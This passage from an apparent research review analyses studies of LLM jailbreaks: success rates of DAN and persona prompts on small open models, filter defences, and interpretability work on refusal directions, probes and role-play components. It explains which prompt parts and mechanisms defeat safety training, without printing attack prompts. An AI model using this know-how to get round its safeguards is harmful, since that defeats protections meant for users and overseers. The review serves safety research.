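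| Model | Completed runs out of 73 | Successful jailbreaks | Success rate, all runs | Success rate, completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B (Google) | 53 | 49 | 67% | 92% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (Meta) | 52 | 36 | 49% | 69% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B (Alibaba) | 55 | 8 | 11% | 15% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (Meta) | 42 | 7 | 10% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B (DeepSeek) | 55 | 1 | 1% | 2% |
| Qwen 3 4B (Alibaba) | 0 | 0 | 0% | Not measurable |

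Some of these texts clearly still worked on newer models, but the rates are uncertain because many runs timed out. Qwen 3 4B completed no runs, so its count of zero successful jailbreaks doesn't measure its safety. The team reports that long, complex prompts often caused such problems, so the missing runs may include many of the elaborate persona prompts that users favour.

Jaiswal and colleagues conclude from differences in success rates that some popular Reddit jailbreaks are "largely outdated or patched". Prompts from one Reddit forum never succeeded, and those from another succeeded 3.3% of the time, compared with 31.5% for prompts from a Discord community.

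That conclusion goes beyond the experiment. The team didn't test the prompts on any older model, so the weakest ones may never have worked well. "Patched" is also an odd description of open models, because a developer can't change a copy that someone has already downloaded. The developer could train the next model to refuse known prompts, but a low success rate on that model doesn't show that the developer did so.

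The oldest family does surprisingly well in the same results. Prompts from the source labelled "Reddit/DAN" succeeded 26.9% of the time, which is consistent with 29 successes in 108 attempts (18 prompts on each of six models). If so, 18 of those attempts were on Qwen 3 4B, which completed no runs. Excluding them would raise the success rate to 32%, even with every other timeout counted as a failure.

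Students in the Sapienza challenge had a similar success rate with DAN prompts on Minerva-7B, succeeding in 7 of 22 conversations. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the tasks and judges differed and both samples are small. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that DAN prompts had stopped working on small models by the time of these tests.

Applying these rates to the large commercial chatbots of 2026 would be wrong, because the models in both studies have between one and seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and their safety training varies widely. Neither study gives a success rate for the same requests without a jailbreak prompt, so some of the successes may not have needed one.

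Jaiswal and colleagues also tried five defences with a different set of 74 prompts. A filter that searched for known phrases and patterns was the weakest, with about 42% of the prompts still succeeding on Llama 3.2 3B. Comparing each prompt's overall meaning with stored examples of attacks worked somewhat better. The most effective defence used a language model to review the answer before the user saw it. Like the test with attack programs, these results suggest that familiar wording is an unreliable way to detect jailbreaks, although the team didn't separate old prompts from new ones.

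### Whether a strategy survives

None of these four studies follows the same prompts by category through several generations of models. Shen and colleagues come closest because they kept the prompts fixed while the model changed, but they report results only for the main and smaller families. Jaiswal and colleagues sorted their prompts into five categories, including role-play, but break down the jailbreak results by model and source rather than by category.

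Labelling the prompts from the three-snapshot test now would be easy but might reveal little about which strategies last. Most of the prompts failed on the November snapshot, so most categories would have success rates near zero. The few that still worked could all share a strategy by chance, or could have worked because their wording was less familiar.

The persuasion experiments by Meincke and colleagues are better evidence that a strategy can outlast the prompts that use it. After the researchers wrote new prompts and made some of the seven persuasion principles less obvious, all seven still raised compliance on the newer models of 2026, though by less on average than in 2025.

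Researchers could run a similar test of users' own strategies on successive generations of open models, since anyone who has downloaded the older versions can still use them. They would test an older and a newer model on old and new prompts from each category, with no wording shared between the two sets of prompts. If the old prompts lost much more of their gain than the new ones, the newer model would probably be responding to familiar wording. If both sets lost about the same amount in one category and little in the others, that would be evidence that the newer model had become more resistant to that category's strategy.

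## What happens inside the model

Two prompts can get the same label because they look alike to the person labeling them, yet work on a model in different ways. Researchers can check this with open models, whose internal calculations they can record and change. If all pretending prompts had one internal effect and all privilege escalation prompts had another, the categories would describe how models fail as well as how people write.

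### Two ways safety training can fail

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes the best-known theory, which is that safety training fails in two ways. One is "competing objectives". Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse forbidden requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For example, a user can dictate a friendly opening for the answer. The model has been trained to follow such harmless instructions, and text that begins that way rarely turns into a refusal.

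The other is "mismatched generalisation". A model learns from much more varied text in its first stage of training than in its safety training, so it may understand requests in forms that the safety training never covered. When Wei and colleagues put forbidden requests into a standard text encoding, GPT-4 answered 34% of them. GPT-3.5 answered 3%, mostly because it couldn't read the encoding.

To test the theory, Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods on 32 forbidden requests and labelled the answers by hand. GPT-4 answered eight requests when the prompt's rules excluded the usual wording of a refusal, and none when those rules were reversed. Dictating a suggestive opening worked on seven requests and a neutral opening on two, but this difference could be due to chance. These comparisons suggest that the content of the instructions mattered, though the researchers call their confirmation indirect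 because they could not look inside the models.

Their results also show that success rates can vary widely within a category. Four role-play prompts from Jailbreak Chat succeeded on 75%, 53%, 50% and 0% of the requests to GPT-4. The one that always failed as a user message succeeded on 53% when the researchers put it in the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation.

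Claude v1.3 resisted all four prompts almost completely. (The paper's text gives a success rate of 0% for role-play, but its table shows 9% for one prompt.) Claude also refused a harmless question when it was placed inside these prompts, which suggests that Anthropic had trained it against this kind of text. Other methods still worked on Claude, one of them 84% of the time, so training against one category hadn't removed the underlying weaknesses.

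### Where the psychological categories fit

Wei and colleagues explain the DAN persona by competing objectives, and translation and split-up requests by mismatched generalisation. If we extend their definitions to the other strategies, every category plausibly fits both explanations.

| Category | As competing objectives | As mismatched generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Pretending | Instructions for playing a character conflict with the training to refuse | Safety training included few requests set in fiction |
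| Attention shifting | Completing a text conflicts with breaking off to refuse | Safety training didn't cover the language or format |
| Privilege escalation | The claimed mode comes with orders to obey | Safety training included few claims of that kind |
| Emotional pressure | A plea conflicts with refusal by appealing to the training to help | Safety training included few refusals of distressed users |

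Attention shifting is the category that most clearly divides between the two failure modes. Continuing a story and translating a request both turn the question into another task, but the first relies mainly on the model's tendency to continue text and the second on a gap in its safety training. Each failure mode also covers several categories, so neither scheme can replace the other.

Some prompts may not fit either explanation. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refines the theory based on which kinds of language each stage of training covered. As an example of competing objectives, it gives a harmful request disguised as an educational question. But if the disguise works, the model has no conflict to resolve, because the request looks like one it should answer.

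### Directions and probes

A language model processes text in successive layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Researchers can treat each list as a point in space and the difference between two points as a direction.

To find a direction for harmfulness, they record the activations for many harmful and harmless requests, then subtract one average from the other:

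direction = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

Suppose each list had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The direction would be (4, 0), so only the first number distinguishes the two groups. A new request at (4, 7) would be further along this direction than one at (2, 7), so it would look more harmful by this measure.

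A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict something from the activations. A simple one calculates

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *a* + *b*))

where *a* is the list of activations, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The prediction could be that the prompt is a jailbreak, or that the model will comply with it.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. For example, a probe might distinguish long prompts from short ones even if length has no effect on the model's refusals. Researchers therefore also change the activations and check whether the answers change. Any large change to the activations can alter an answer, so these experiments need a control, such as a random change of the same size.

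### Overlap between jailbreak types

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) looked for a direction in a model's activations for each type of jailbreak. The researchers collected 25 types, mostly from Wei and colleagues, applied them to 352 harmful requests, and gave the resulting prompts to four open models. For each type that worked well, they averaged the difference between the activations for a request with the jailbreak and for the same request without it.

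Prompts of the same type formed clusters, as expected, since they share most of their text. In two versions of Vicuna, types with an evil persona were also close to each other, as were types that dictate the style of the answer. This is some evidence that a model's internal representations can group prompts much as human coders do, but the pattern was weaker in the other two models.

The directions for the different types also overlapped, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 would mean the same direction. If each direction were the sum of a part common to all types and an unrelated part of its own, a similarity of 0.5 would mean that each part made up half of the squared length.

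Next, the researchers took jailbreaks that had succeeded and subtracted one type's direction while the model processed them. The success rate fell from 100% to an average of 14% or less for every type's direction, and usually to below 5%. A random change of the same size only lowered it to between 57% and 71%. The models refused readable jailbreaks even when the subtracted direction came from meaningless strings generated by an algorithm.

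Ball and colleagues take this as a sign that different jailbreaks may share a mechanism. But each direction runs from a bare request to the same request with other text around it, so subtracting it may work by making the prompt look more like a bare harmful request, which the model refuses. A direction built from surrounding text that doesn't prevent refusal would be a better control than a random change. The 25 jailbreak types included a few with such text, but the researchers built directions only for the effective types.

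They also tested whether different jailbreaks work by weakening the model's harmfulness signal. In most of the models, successful jailbreaks lowered this signal at the end of the prompt, but not in proportion to how often they succeeded. Hiding the request among poems lowered it more than most other jailbreak types did, but succeeded only 30% to 63% of the time. On Qwen 14B, an evil persona lowered it less but succeeded 97% of the time.

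### Predicting which attempts succeed

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes to predict which attempts would succeed. (They report 10,800 attempts, 300 more than 35 × 300, possibly because they also counted the plain requests.) The probes used only the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything.

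When the test prompts used the same methods as the training prompts, the best probes were right more than 80% of the time on three of the five models and at least 70% on the other two. The researchers then left one of the ten most successful methods out of the training data and tested the probes on it. Average accuracy on the omitted methods ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and the kind of probe. Only one model, Ministral 8B, had averages above 64%, and some probes did worse than guessing.

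Kirch and colleagues conclude that different methods exploit distinct features of the model. But a probe could produce these results just by recognising the method. Suppose method A succeeds in 90 of 100 attempts and method B in 10 of 100. A probe that always predicts success for A and failure for B will be right 90% of the time, without any information about why an attempt works. If a new method resembles A but succeeds only 10% of the time, the probe will be right only 10% of the time.

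Success rates in the study varied widely by method. On Llama 3.1 8B, the median method succeeded 4% of the time and the best about 40%. Accuracy is also a harsh measure here, because a probe might rank a new method's attempts correctly but put most of them on the wrong side of its cut-off.

An intervention suggests that at least some of what one kind of probe had learned applied beyond the jailbreak methods in its training data. The researchers used 100 plain harmful requests from Shen and colleagues' study, none of which contained a jailbreak. Without intervention, the models complied with 21% of them. Compliance rose to 41% when the researchers shifted the activations towards what the probe associated with jailbreak success, and fell to 5% when they shifted them the other way.

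### Whether the two studies conflict

Ball and colleagues compared requests with and without a jailbreak, while Kirch and colleagues compared successful jailbreak attempts with failed ones. All the methods could cause the same change in the model that makes success possible, while other features determine which attempts succeed.

Suppose a model's refusal signal is 10 for plain harmful requests, and every jailbreak lowers it to 4. The model answers if the signal is below 5 and the model can carry out the task in the prompt. Reversing this drop brings the signal back to 10, so every jailbreak fails, as in Ball and colleagues' experiment. But the signal is 4 for both successful and failed attempts, so a probe can't use it to tell them apart. The probe has to use other features, such as whether the model can decode the text, and those won't help with a method that requires no decoding, as Kirch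 and colleagues found.

The measurements are therefore compatible, but the stronger interpretations are not, because jailbreaks can't all work through a single mechanism and also through features that don't overlap. However, Ball and colleagues write that lowering the harmfulness signal may not be the only way to jailbreak a model, and Kirch and colleagues allow that there may be shared features their probes could not detect.

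Running both tests on the same models and prompts would show how much of the disagreement remains. To test the psychological categories, researchers would also have to leave one whole category at a time out of the probe's training data. Kirch and colleagues left out single methods, so a probe tested on one persona prompt could still have been trained on others.

### Users' prompts inside eight models

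Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, mainly used prompts written by people, including persona and role-play prompts. They recorded activations for jailbreak and ordinary prompts in eight models, compressed the activations to 20 numbers per prompt, and trained a classifier for each layer. The classifiers separated the two groups well in every model, often from the early layers onwards.

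Three of the eight models were base models, trained to predict text but not to be safe. The classifiers could tell jailbreak prompts from ordinary ones in these models too, although there was no trained refusal to overcome. They may therefore have recognised a kind of writing, such as long instructions with a character and many rules, rather than the process by which safety training fails. The researchers warn that a layer's ability to separate the prompts isn't evidence that it causes the jailbreak.

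They also tried skipping the layers that reacted most strongly to jailbreak prompts. On 100 jailbreak prompts from Shen and colleagues' collection, this prevented 78 harmful answers, and 94 of 100 ordinary prompts still got a normal reply. But they counted broken or incoherent text as a success on the jailbreak prompts, and they used a version of Llama with its safety training removed. The experiment shows that the skipped layers helped produce the harmful answers, but it doesn't show that skipping them restored refusals.

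Most of the 22 prompts that still worked used a persona or role-play. The researchers attribute this to the prompts repeating their instructions throughout, so that some of their influence can persist even when the model skips the most affected layers. But such prompts are so common in the collection that they could also make up most of a random sample of 22. The paper gives no success rates by strategy, so readers can't distinguish between these explanations.

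### Recognising harm without refusing

A jailbreak could prevent a refusal by making a harmful request look harmless to the model, or the model could still represent the request as harmful and answer anyway. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, developed a way to distinguish these cases. In three open models, they found that activations at the end of the user's request mainly reflected whether it was harmful. Activations a few tokens later, at the end of the whole input, mainly reflected whether the model would refuse.

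To check that harmfulness and refusal were different signals, the researchers took harmless requests and added a question asking whether the request could cause harm. The models normally answered no. Shifting the activations along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to yes, while shifting them along the refusal direction still produced a no. *HARC* (2026) reports a similar separation between the two directions in some layers of models from five families.

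Zhao and colleagues then compared jailbreaks that used meaningless strings, templates, and the persuasion techniques of Zeng and colleagues. Persuasion could make a model judge a harmful request to be harmless, whereas the other methods mainly weakened the refusal signal. This finding supports treating persuasion as a separate category and fits the explanation that persuasive prompts work by making a request look legitimate.

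The result doesn't clearly favour either explanation in Wei and colleagues' theory. A model that detects harm but complies may be giving priority to its other instructions, which would be competing objectives. Ball and colleagues point out that mismatched generalisation could produce the same result, if the model detects that an unusual request is harmful but its safety training never connected that form of request to a refusal.

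### Taking a role-play prompt apart

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, examined pretending in more detail. They wrote four role-play prompts and paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. They then measured the difference in activations between the two requests, with and without the role-play:

strength = (*d*<sub>role-play</sub> · *d*<sub>plain</sub>) / |*d*<sub>plain</sub>|²

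Here *d* is the average difference between the harmful and harmless requests. A strength of 1 means that role-play leaves this difference intact along its original direction, and 0 means that role-play removes the difference along that direction.

In the later layers of three models, when role-play had turned a refusal into an answer, the distinction between harmful and harmless survived at the request itself (strength 0.75 to 0.80) but had mostly disappeared just before the answer began (0.09 to 0.14). When the model still refused, the strength just before the response was 0.26 to 0.30. This is still far below 1, so a large drop doesn't always lead to an answer.

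The researchers also split each prompt into a persona, a scenario, and closing instructions about the task and the output. They tested every combination of the three parts on four models. Without the persona, adding the closing instructions to the scenario raised harmful compliance by an average of 54 percentage points, and adding the scenario to the instructions raised it by 38. Adding the persona to both raised it by only 12 points. The persona is the part that someone classifying the prompts would notice first, but it wasn't the main reason they succeeded. It may have had less room to make a difference because the other two parts already worked well together.

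In Llama 3.1 8B, the scenario and the closing instructions also worked through partly different components, although a coder would label the whole prompt as pretending. Replacing the outputs of three components with those from a prompt without the scenario lowered harmful compliance by 56 points. For the closing instructions, the most effective replacement was in a different kind of component in an earlier layer, and it lowered compliance by 33 points.

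The researchers wrote these prompts for the experiment and gave them professional settings, such as a military or academic one. A prompt like DAN, which uses an amoral character, might depend more on the persona.

### Evidence for an internal character

Two studies suggest that some persona prompts do activate something like a character. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) uses a program that breaks down GPT-4o's activations into about two million features, of which only 64 are active for any token. One of these features responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. A randomly chosen user-written persona jailbreak also activates this feature more strongly than a random ordinary prompt 96% of the time, and more strongly than a random jailbreak of another kind 93% of the time.

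This is the best evidence here that a category of users' prompts produces a distinctive pattern of activity inside the model. But a prompt that describes an immoral character should activate a feature for immoral characters whether or not the model complies. The comparison shows that the model represents the character but doesn't establish that this representation causes the model to comply.

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to linking the character to the answer. In a model fine-tuned to have an evil persona, successful persona jailbreaks strongly activated a direction for that persona, while failed direct requests did not. However, the two groups differed in both persona use and success, so either could explain the difference in activation. The measurements also came from the model's responses, and an answer in an evil character's voice would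 probably activate that direction anyway. Comparing activations for successful and failed persona prompts before the model answers would separate these possibilities.

Even harmless roles can affect refusals. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tested ordinary role prompts that users had shared, such as ones for tutoring or translation. A philosophy tutor role raised the jailbreak success rate by 50 percentage points, while a performance engineer role lowered it by 10. These opposite shifts suggest that "role-play" is too broad a label to describe a single effect.

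### Testing a psychological explanation

A psychological description can be accurate without describing the model's internal state. *Blind Compliance* (2026) interprets one popular set of persona jailbreaks as a re-enactment of coercive control, based on the language and tactics that the user directs at the model. It explicitly avoids any argument that depends on what the model experiences. Its claim is about the interaction, so measuring activations could neither confirm nor refute it.

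A psychological explanation of why the model complies makes a stronger claim. It implies that the social meaning of a prompt, such as a threat or an appeal to authority, has an effect that its wording and format don't account for. That claim leads to predictions that researchers could test:

| Test | Result in favour | Result against |
|---|---|---|
| Write the same threat in many different ways | The versions change the activations in a similar way, unlike neutral text of the same length | The change depends on particular words or on the format |
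| Record activations for stories in which a person gives in to a threat | The same direction appears in the stories and the jailbreaks | The two have no more in common than unrelated texts |
| Remove that direction while the model reads new prompts | Threats lose their effect, while ciphers still work | Every strategy weakens equally, or only familiar prompts do |

If the result were positive, the psychological and mechanistic explanations would describe the same process at different levels. They would conflict only if the model's calculations depended on something other than the prompt's social meaning. A positive result would not mean that the model feels threatened, since it could have learned the pattern from human writing.

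An experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues came close to the first test. They asked whether the components behind the scenario's effect distinguished between acting out an activity and analysing it, which would have given pretending a clear meaning inside the model. Moving the components' outputs from one kind of prompt to the other changed compliance by 44 to 59 points. But moving them between different wordings of the analysis instruction also changed compliance, so the components responded at least partly to wording.

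A comparison for emotional pressure would need a narrower group of prompts than Zhao and colleagues' persuasion group, because the techniques they took from Zeng and colleagues range from logical appeals to threats. A logical appeal might lower the harmfulness signal by giving a plausible reason, while a threat might leave that signal unchanged and weaken only the refusal. Averaging the two would hide this difference, which psychological categories are supposed to capture.
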